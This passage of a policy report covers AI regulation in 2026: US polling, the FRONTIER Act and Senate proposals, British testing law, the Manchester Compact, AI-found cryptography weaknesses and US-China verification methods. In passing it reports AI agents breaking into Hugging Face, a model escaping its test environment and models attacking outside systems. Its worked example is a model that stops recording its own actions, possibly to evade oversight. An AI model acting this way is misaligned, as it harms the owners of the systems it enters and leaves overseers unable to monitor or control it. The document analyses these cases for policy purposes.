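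Surveys differ on whether Americans think the United States or China leads in AI. In Pew Research Center (2026), respondents who picked a country chose China over the United States by three to one. *People around the world see a winner on AI*, an article about a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, reported the same month that just over half of Americans saw the United States as the dominant AI power. Pew's response options included "about equally advanced" and "not sure", but these can't fully explain the difference, because the three-to-one ratio excludes people who chose them. In 11 of the 15 countries in the other poll, including Britain, France and Canada, people saw China as the leader.

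Polls that ask only about AI also show little about how much people care about it. In July, when Pew Research Center (2026) let registered voters name issues in their own words, the economy came first at 29%, followed by government ethics, immigration and healthcare. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that threats to democracy and the economy were voters' top issues that month. Concern about AI may have grown since, as a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that most voters thought Trump and Congress were not taking its risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations (Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). But neither party has much to gain from this concern yet, since AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither of them to handle AI well.

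### Supporting tests and accepting a lost lead

Officials could wrongly cite these polls as evidence that people who support testing would accept Chinese leadership in AI, or that people who don't want to fall behind oppose testing. When the AI Policy Institute included the criticism that government testing could slow American AI development, 59% supported the testing and 23% opposed it. None of these surveys gave people a realistic length of delay. The federal dispute in May and June was about reviews of 30 or 90 days, and someone who would refuse to let China take the lead might accept a month's delay.

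The surveys provide even less evidence about unexplained risk, because their questions mostly name particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, without describing what testers have failed to establish. Lundgren and Tallberg did find that people who saw AI's effects on society as more unpredictable preferred safety more strongly. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it, but respondents did not have to give anything up by agreeing.

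Two other questions in that survey asked about a temporary ban on building more powerful systems until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was compulsory safety measures, they preferred the measures by 66% to 21%. Many people are evidently willing to put the burden of proof on developers if the only alternative is no regulation, but they prefer rules that let development continue.

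## Bills in Congress for audits and blocking powers, June to December 2026

No federal law requires outsiders to examine a frontier model before its release. The only known federal order blocking frontier models, issued against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, relied on export controls. Three proposals in Congress would go further. In June a bipartisan House group drafted a proposal to require reviews by licensed outside evaluators, and in July it added a power to suspend a model. By September senior senators were negotiating a separate proposal for a power to block models. All three proposals would also override at least some state AI laws.

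### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first proposal on 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a 269-page discussion draft that also covers jobs, fraud and research. Its heaviest duties would apply to the same large developers as those in California's SB 53.

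These developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an evaluator licensed by CAISI. Every six months the evaluator would report on whether the developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. Illinois's auditors will not judge adequacy. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI.

Both House texts define a company's safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Both define catastrophic risk roughly as SB 53 does. This test is hard to apply to an unexplained risk, because nobody can estimate its probability.

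On 23 July the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They had spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed the override of state law, according to Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press statements. They also assigned licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours.

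The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by spending as well as revenue, and spending is probably a better guide to who is near the frontier. But a company with revenue of $50 million or less over three years would be exempt from the framework and audit duties however much it spent. A well-funded laboratory that kept its models for its own research could avoid most of the scrutiny. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the law could not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

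Unlike SB 53, both House texts would require developers to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Under either text, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, has no section on whistleblowers, which was a useful part of the June draft. The draft would have protected any employee or contractor who reported a violation of federal AI law, and anyone punished for reporting one could have recovered double their lost pay. The FRONTIER Act's narrower override of state law probably leaves California's whistleblower protections in place.

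Trahan issued further revisions on 19 November. The table describes the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July and leaves out the SAFE AI Act, which appeared in outline in November.

| | Great American AI Act, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate draft, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is public | Full text of a discussion draft | Full text of an introduced bill | Press reports only |
| Who is covered | Main duties: developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Audits: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years. Licensed evaluators: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Developers of the most advanced models |
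| Who tests | An evaluator with a CAISI licence | An independent auditor; for the largest companies, also an evaluator with a licence from the Under Secretary | In dispute |
| Who picks and pays the evaluator | The company hires it | The company hires it; an auditor's pay cannot depend on the result | Not reported |
| How often | Every six months | Audits every year; evaluators' reports at least every six months | Not reported |
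| What the public sees | Frameworks and release reports | The same, plus redacted audits, evaluators' reports and final emergency orders | Not reported |
| What officials can order | Extra audits; courts can impose fines and injunctions | The same for the largest companies, plus suspension of any frontier model's development, release or internal use | A block on the release of certain models |
| State law | No state laws specifically on AI model development, for three years | No state rules on disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk, permanently | Overridden, extent not reported |

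### How independent the evaluators would be

Under both House texts, a company would choose its own licensed evaluator and could look for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act limits this danger by requiring evaluators to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. An evaluator would also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. This gives evaluators a strong reason to put their concerns in writing.

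Officials would see much more than they do in California. The company would have to give its evaluator unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the Under Secretary could ask for the evaluator's full report and the evidence behind it. A company that gave a model only to selected partners for security reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, could delay publishing its release report. But it would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time the partners got access.

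Both texts would protect evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, few organisations might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the main penalty for a careless evaluator would then be losing its licence, and officials might hesitate to revoke it if only two or three evaluators existed.

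Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal to date. He likes that it would license evaluators instead of writing technical standards into law. That is sensible while test methods change so quickly. But licensing evaluators would not create an agreed way to check for loss of control, which Cotra found was missing.

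Even if officials met every deadline, the largest companies might not need an evaluator until about 18 months after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and companies would have up to a year after the first suitable evaluator got its licence.

### The power to suspend a model

Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which has no such delay, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one that a company used only internally.

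The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement and lasting up to 45 days. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would need written reasons and would last up to 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

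A provisional order followed by one final order could stop a model for 135 days. That is longer than the best open-weight Chinese model has recently lagged behind the frontier, so supporters of faster development can point to a real drawback. But the order would apply to one company's model, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the danger had passed.

This power would be more predictable than the largely unexplained export order against Fable 5. The FRONTIER Act would make it the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping the technology from foreigners, so the bill would not completely prevent another such order.

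The Secretary would still have a lot of discretion. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, unless the company challenged the law itself as unconstitutional. A politically motivated Secretary could delay a company's launch for six weeks before a judge considered whether the danger was real.

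### A warning one week before release

Suppose the company behind Alder, the example model from the first section, is large enough that every duty in both House texts applies to it, and its last review was satisfactory. Seven days before release, its evaluator finds that Alder sometimes stops recording its own actions during long tasks. Nobody can tell whether this is a harmless shortcut it learned in training or a way of avoiding oversight.

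The June draft would give the evaluator seven days to tell CAISI that its earlier approval no longer held, and the warning might arrive on release day. The company would then have another week to send CAISI its response, along with the evaluator's opinion of whether the response was adequate, and could release Alder in the meantime. If the company had promised in its own framework to hold back a model with this fault, the release would break the law, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the promise. The evaluator would have to involve the Attorney General only if it decided that the company's failure to comply posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That requirement might not apply if the company had followed every rule and still found something alarming.

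**Under the FRONTIER Act**, the evaluator would have the same seven days to warn the Under Secretary and the company. The company would have a week to describe its plan, and the evaluator another week to judge it. If the evaluator decided that shortfalls in Alder's safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, early enough for an order before the release.

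Which route applied would depend on how the evaluator described something it did not understand. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a risk can qualify even if the disaster itself is far off. A cautious evaluator could say that releasing a model that sometimes hides its actions would immediately create such a risk. The company could answer that a catastrophic risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and that a danger nobody can explain does not meet that test. If the evaluator was unsure and said nothing about it, the company could release Alder on schedule unless the Secretary intervened.

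A short automatic pause would handle this case better. If the company had to wait for the evaluator's opinion of its plan, the FRONTIER Act's deadlines would limit the delay to two weeks after the warning. That is about half the 30 days that Trump's order allows for voluntary testing, and no one would have to declare an emergency.

Under the Senate draft, the government might be able to block the release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people with knowledge of the talks. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The evaluator's warning would probably be strong evidence against a company that released the model anyway and caused harm. But negotiators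 had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, so the draft does not specify what the evaluator should do.

### The argument for one national standard

The sponsors present their bills as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would ensure that the country "remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The June draft would override state law on the grounds of "international competitiveness". A supporter quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* argued that a clear national standard would make it easier for American companies to innovate and compete.

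A single standard would save companies little at present because the three state laws are similar. The FRONTIER Act would also require more of the largest developers than any of those laws, with reviews every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day. If compliance costs decided the race with China, the bill would weaken the American position. The better argument for a single standard is still the one about future state laws.

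The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of the July bill's override, which covers disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Under the bill, California could not require the independent tests that Governor Newsom proposed in November. It could perhaps still cap AI systems' work on their own successors, because a cap does not clearly fall into any of those three categories. The June draft would probably have barred such a cap for three years.

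Opponents of the June draft object mainly to its preemption of state AI laws. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor on state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard should provide at least as much protection as the laws it overrides. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption.

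The July changes addressed part of this criticism. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had been concerned about the June draft but called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date, according to Capitol Releases. Carson's group, ARI, was less satisfied and objected that the new override would never expire, whereas the June version of the override would have ended after three years, along with the duties on developers.

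Under both texts, the override of state rules would apply as soon as the law took effect, but companies would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks, and officials would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. States might therefore be unable to enforce their rules for several months before the federal replacements began. Congress could close this gap by starting each override on the same day as the federal duty that replaces the state rule.

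### The reply that weak rules cause failures

Rep. Trahan's side uses rivalry as a reason for stricter rules. A statement in her office's July announcement cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment, and said that innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". A later statement urged Congress to act before the next major incident.

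This year's events partly support this reply. OpenAI's September pause and the suspension of Fable 5 both caused delays, and better checks might have prevented some of that delay. However, no American company has yet lost its lead because of a safety failure. The claim would be more convincing with evidence that outside evaluators catch faults that companies miss.

Competition could also weaken the FRONTIER Act's test, which compares a model's benefits with its risks but does not define the benefits. A company could therefore count staying ahead of China as a benefit, and the more officials feared falling behind, the more risk the test would allow. ARI objects to letting developers weigh benefits against risks, since they have a strong incentive to release, but it credits the bill with giving the government a way to halt a model. Licensed evaluators would check the company's judgement, but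 they would have no definition of benefits to apply either.

The FRONTIER Act applies to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which on paper includes a Chinese company with American customers. As with SB 1047, it would be hard to enforce against a Chinese company that only posted its weights online. A suspension would also cover later models trained on the suspended model's outputs, but it would bind only the developer and those knowingly working with it, so a foreign rival that had copied those outputs could continue.

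The June draft would at least produce better evidence about rivals by requiring CAISI to report on how competitors' safety standards and security practices differ from American ones. Officials seldom make this comparison when they say that rules help China. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office also describes American-led coalitions on technical standards, which would exclude China unless the US Trade Representative certified that it complied with world trade rules. Excluding China might strengthen American influence over the standards, but it would make them less useful as a basis for limits that both countries accept.

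The FRONTIER Act would give OpenAI, Google and Meta part of the preemption they sought in 2025, which OpenAI had linked to competition with China. It would also make reviews compulsory. The bill is closer to Anthropic's position, which supports mandatory outside evaluators and a legal power to block unsafe releases.

### Where the bills stand

The June draft was released for public comment, and its provisions on frontier models now appear mainly in the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent that bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. It had six sponsors, three from each party, and neither committee had acted on it by 9 September.

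The Senate draft had not been published by mid-September. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was negotiating it with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess to focus on child safety, but said in September that the committee might still hold one. Stan reports that Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The SAFE AI Act is at an even earlier stage. Some proposals would create a new Senate committee, which could change who handles AI legislation.

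Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Republicans now control both chambers. If Democrats win either one, they will choose its committee chairs and decide which bills get a hearing there from January. In the House, that could help Trahan, but it would also give more influence to Democrats who dislike overriding state law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours. In the Senate, Cruz would lose his committee chairmanship and Thune would lose control of the schedule, so Klobuchar would be in a stronger position to insist on government testing.

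Trump would still have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override his veto. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. But Trump also needs Congress to pass the national standard he wants in place of state laws. If Democrats controlled a chamber, they could demand audits and a blocking power in return. The FRONTIER Act already contains a version of that bargain, and a Democratic majority would probably try to add an expiry date to the Act's override of state law.

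## Britain, the G20 and proposals for international checks, September to December 2026

Britain has tested frontier models since 2023 but builds few of them. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, and even London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. British ministers therefore have little lead to protect. They worry instead that strict rules would make foreign companies keep their newest models out of the country.

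### What Britain's testing depends on

No British law gives the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) a right to examine a frontier model. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that a minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute already had pre-release access to recent models from developers including Google DeepMind, and that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. oliritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that if the institute finds a serious risk, it can advise the developer to reduce it but can't make the developer act.

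UK AISI receives £80 million a year. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, compared that with more than £2 trillion of annual spending on AI worldwide, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The institute's funding is about 0.004% of that total, but the comparison is not very informative, because much of the £2 trillion pays for chips and data centres, and nobody knows what share would be enough for testing. The latest Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government did not specify in its announcement how much of that would go to testing.

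In September, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) faced a problem with access to new models that more money would not have solved. On the 22nd, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security...* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. The White House wanted to secure American systems first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

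The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). By then the three models had been on sale for almost three weeks. UK AISI could test them as any other customer could, but it had missed the chance to find faults before the public did.

### The case for a British law

In September, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed case on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Its members, from three parties, praised UK AISI but wrote that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree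 about a model's safety.

They identified ten gaps in British rules. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and how much risk are acceptable. The table lists the other nine, with the nearest binding rule elsewhere. The last column matters for the argument about losing access to foreign models, because a duty that doesn't delay a release gives a company less reason to avoid the country.

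| Gap in British rules | Nearest binding rule elsewhere | Could closing the gap delay a release in Britain? |
|---|---|---|
| No legal right of access to models | The European Commission can demand access | Yes, if the release must wait for a test |
| No independent check of safety claims | Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 | Only if the check must come first |
| Weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment | California requires large developers to publish how they manage internal use | Not directly, and most of this work happens abroad |
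| No safety evidence before release | The EU requires developers to test and document their most capable models | Yes, if the evidence is not ready |
| No compulsory incident reports | California and the EU require them | No |
| No power to stop a model | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw one | Yes, when officials use it |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open weights | The EU's duties cover open models with systemic risk | Yes, though copies posted abroad would still reach Britain |
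| Weak liability and redress | California's attorney general is suing OpenAI under existing law | Not directly, but it could discourage one |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | California protects some safety staff | No |

The committee also argued that regulation would help Britain compete, because people and businesses won't adopt AI they don't trust. It cited estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. Those estimates indicate what adoption might be worth, but they don't show that a testing law would increase adoption, which depends on price and usefulness as well as trust.

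The members acknowledged that the main weakness of a national law is that most of the best models come from companies outside British jurisdiction, and Chinese developers increasingly release theirs as open weights. The committee therefore wanted both a domestic law and an international convention, and it has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure the convention during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies.

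### Burnham's Manchester Compact

In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham began offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). He named the plan and gave some details on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI.

UK AISI had briefed him the day before. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote in a letter that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. To show how much AI research is now automated, they reported that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September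 at about twice its human researchers' pay, excluding shares.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the proposed Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
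- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is mostly a technical goal, and UK AISI says nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. The second and third are scrutiny requirements. Burnham has not published penalties, thresholds or a way to stop a dangerous model. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards may make the guardrails specific enough to test whether a company meets them.

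The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement on international checks because its members include the United States, China and the EU, but it works by consensus, so it can't impose rules on a member that objects. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) therefore concludes that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Trump has rejected a slowdown, and China prefers a UN-led framework. Neither position rules out an agreement to share incident reports or common tests, and such an agreement would slow development much less than a limit on its pace.

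At home, Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. His government is passing a cybersecurity bill that will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital could then have a legal duty to report an AI-assisted attack, while the AI's developer would have no equivalent duty in Britain. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before international talks finish.

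### Whether a testing law would cost Britain access

Metreweli went further than the prime minister on testing. At the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December, she asked American and Chinese developers to let outside researchers test their models before release (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She wanted such testing to become as established as safety assessment in aviation and medicine, and to include open-weight models, because "released models cannot be recalled".

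The next day Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law to require it. He told the BBC that a legal step that lost Britain access to frontier models would be "counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He said no single country could deal with the problem by passing a law, because the best models appear first in the United States and later in China.

Reynolds applies a version of the competitive argument to a country that buys AI instead of leading in it. The argument depends on the claims that companies would rather avoid Britain than comply with a law, and that Britain's access to AI is reasonably secure without one.

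The second claim is doubtful, because the US government interrupted UK AISI's access in September even though Britain had no testing law. In June, the American export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had cut off foreign users everywhere. A month later, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the White House was choosing which companies could use new models. Each decision depended on American security policy, so Britain can lose access however lightly it regulates.

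Evidence on the first claim is thinner. The best-known cases of companies withholding AI products from the EU involved laws other than the AI Act. But the EU has more than six times as many people as Britain, so leaving it would cost a company much more. Its rules also don't make developers wait for government approval. A British law requiring official testing before release would be stricter and cover a smaller market.

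The events of September also provide an argument for Reynolds's position. If British law had banned the sale of any frontier model that UK AISI had not examined, Anthropic and OpenAI could not have sold their models in Britain until the US government ended its request to keep them from the institute. British users would have waited up to 19 days for the three models because of a decision made in another country. A longer delay could have been a real disadvantage, especially for people using the models to defend British networks.

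Legislators could avoid much of this problem by letting a release go ahead if the institute had not finished testing within a fixed period, or by accepting results from an American test. They could also begin with incident reports and whistleblower protection, which don't delay releases. Reynolds's objection is therefore reasonable against a strict rule on sales, but it is weak against most of the committee's list and doesn't justify leaving incident reports voluntary.

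### The cryptography findings

In December, American officials and companies faced a different conflict between disclosure and rivalry. Much encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is simple, but recovering them from the product should take an ordinary computer far too long to be practical. A mathematical shortcut for reversing such a calculation could let someone read messages or forge signatures that were thought to be secure.

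In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had reported the findings to the American government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

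The companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had been privately discussing their progress with officials since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report of 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the research and then restrict it to a small team working closely with the agency.

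VandeHei also reported a request for a pause and wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*). These accounts are at least partly compatible, because a pause in code-breaking research would leave most AI development unaffected. In their joint statement, the companies neither confirmed nor denied the request.

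The administration reportedly asked the leading companies to stop a line of research partly because it feared that China could steal the work. Competition is more often used as an argument against restrictions. A few months earlier, in May, Trump had dropped a voluntary 90-day review because he thought it might endanger the American lead. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, officials already have something close to a veto over models, without published rules or a known way to appeal.

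The US government's public warnings were hard to interpret. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice that day described the discoveries as "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always...* (2026). Both can be true if the danger is serious but not yet practical. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named an affected algorithm, so outsiders can't judge the danger.

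There are good reasons to withhold the methods. An attacker who knew where to look might need much less skill and computing power to find the same weakness. Defenders can act without the details, since the advice to everyone is to move to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

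A pause in the research is harder to justify. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing down, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement. Both companies have an interest in continuing their own research, but the argument holds regardless, because the weaknesses have always existed and a pause in California doesn't prevent a researcher in Beijing from finding them.

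Her objection is strongest if rivals would make the discoveries independently. If they would mostly depend on stolen American work, doing less of that work or guarding it better would delay them. Nobody outside the companies and governments can tell which is closer to the truth. In early December, the best open-weight Chinese model was about three months behind the best released models. These findings came from unreleased models, so defenders may have somewhat longer than that, but it is still very little time to replace encryption in banks, hospitals and government departments. Better security around the research seems more useful than a pause, because it protects against theft and still lets defenders learn what is at risk.

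The episode also exposed another gap in disclosure law. California does not require companies to report the discovery of a mathematical weakness, although the consequences could affect almost everyone who uses the internet. The companies appear to have told the government voluntarily.

### How the United States and China could check each other

A promise to test AI models would be more useful if each side could verify that the other was keeping it. Verification would discourage the cheating that, in the race models, can undermine a shared safety floor. The third step of Amodei's plan to pace the frontier also depends on verification.

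*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers for the Safe AI Forum, examines how this might work. It starts by turning broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, "Alder is safe", about the example model from the first section, is too vague. A checkable claim would be that Alder's developer ran an agreed set of tests on this exact model before release and that the score was below an agreed limit.

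Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Applied to Alder, **oversight** could mean that inspectors acceptable to both governments watch the tests at the company's offices, read the records on its machines and take away only a short form confirming the result. The model's weights and the test questions would stay in the building.

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory, checking what left the gate without touring the production line, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But missiles are large and easier to count than copies of a model's weights, which fit on a few disks. The record between the United States and China is also less encouraging. In the 1990s the two countries' nuclear laboratories worked together on guarding and accounting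 for nuclear material, until American accusations of Chinese espionage ended the exchange.

**Proof** would rely more on mathematics than on inspectors. The company could publish a hash of Alder's weights, a short code like the one Anthropic used for its list of unfixed flaws. The testers could do the same for their questions. After the test, the company could produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret data used in it. A Chinese official could then confirm that the model with that hash got the claimed score, without seeing the weights or the questions.

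Such proofs take far more computation than the test itself, which is a serious obstacle for a frontier model. They also can't show that the company has no second, untested model. Many of them rely on cryptography, so their designers would have to avoid any mathematics that the December findings have weakened.

**Infrastructure** means the chips and data centres that developers need. Meters could record how much computation each large cluster did, so a big secret training run would leave a trace. This could reveal the second model that a proof would miss. Metering works only if inspectors know where the chips are, and smugglers supplied many of China's. Each side would also have to trust the meters. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking functions in its chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any.

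The three approaches work best together, because each covers a weakness in the others. Shih and colleagues caution that some of the mechanisms are less mature than others, and that practical arrangements will need more research, more testing and the involvement of officials and companies. They also discuss how the two countries could develop the tools in a way both trust. Joint trust in the tools may be the best place to begin, since neither side is likely to accept equipment that only the other understands.

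Even perfect verification would confirm only that both countries had run the agreed tests, and those tests might miss an unexplained risk. Checks on release would also miss internal deployment unless the agreement covered it. An early agreement could therefore cover facts that are easier to establish, such as whether a test took place, how much computing power a training run used and whether a company reported an incident.

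Official talks have covered much less. American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024 without issuing a joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check compliance. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Chinese officials in talks in July 2026 defended distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a standard technique. None of these exchanges is publicly known to have produced a plan for the two countries to check each other's tests.

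Metreweli's other proposal in Doha, crisis hotlines with China, would need no inspectors or new mathematics. She described the value of "quiet channels" with adversaries, who are often just as concerned about rapid change (Metreweli, 2026, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*). A hotline couldn't prove that a model was safe. But if an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese network, as models have already done to other outside systems, a quick call could help Beijing tell an accident from an act of war.
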